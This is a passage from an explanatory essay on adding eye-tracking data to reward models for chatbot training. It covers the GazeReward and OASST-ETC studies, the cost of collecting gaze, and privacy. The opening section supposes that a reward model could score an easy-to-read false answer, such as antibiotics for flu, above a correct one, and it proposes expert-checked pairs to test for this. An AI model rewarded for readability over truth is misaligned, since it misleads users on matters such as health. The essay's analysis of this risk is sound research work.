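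Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat flu and gets two responses. The first is "Antibiotics will clear it up in a few days." The second is "Influenza is viral, so antibiotics won't help, but an antiviral such as oseltamivir might." The first is false but easy to read, while "oseltamivir" would slow most people down. A reward model that had learned to associate slow reading with rejected responses might score the false one higher.

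Higher accuracy on preference data doesn't rule this out, because it measures agreement with people's choices, including their mistakes. A better test would use pairs checked by experts, in which the false response is easier to read than the true one. If adding gaze data lowered a reward model's accuracy on these pairs, the model would be rewarding ease of reading over truth. None of these studies reports such a test.

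Eye tracking can reflect human biases, although the GazeReward paper describes it as free of them, unlike questionnaires and other explicit feedback. Readers don't control every fixation, but their vocabulary, goals and familiarity with the language all affect where they look. The paper's own impact statement warns that training data can bias gaze predictors.

### The cost and privacy of recording eyes

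Real gaze is expensive to collect. At 30 pairs per participant, as in OASST-ETC, recording one reader for each of the 6,567 OASST1 training pairs would take about 219 participants, and recording three would take about 657. The OASST-ETC responses also had to fit on one screen and averaged 58 words, far fewer than many chatbot answers. Webcams would be cheaper, but their errors are often large enough to place a fixation on the wrong word.

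Even if researchers recorded the eye movements of the people who compare responses, a reward model that takes gaze as an input would have to use synthetic gaze during reinforcement learning, because the language model keeps writing new responses that nobody has read. Researchers could instead train the reward model to predict real gaze as a second task, so that it needs only text afterwards.

Researchers could test whether real gaze is worth the expense by training otherwise identical reward models with no gaze, synthetic gaze, the annotator's own gaze, or another person's gaze on the same responses. The model trained with the annotator's own gaze would have to outperform the others to show that the recordings add information about that person's preference. If another person's gaze worked equally well, the benefit would come from how people generally read the text, which a good gaze predictor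 might eventually supply.

Synthetic gaze avoids most of the privacy problem because nobody has to be recorded for new texts. For OASST-ETC, the researchers obtained consent and removed personal information from the published data, which include pupil size and skin conductance as well as eye movements. They say the recordings cannot be linked to individual participants.

The recordings still reveal information about readers after their names are removed. In EyeBench, eye movements worked much better for a task that appears to be dyslexia detection than for predicting whether someone had understood a paragraph. A chatbot company that recorded its users' gaze to learn which answers they liked might therefore learn more about their reading difficulties than about the quality of its answers.
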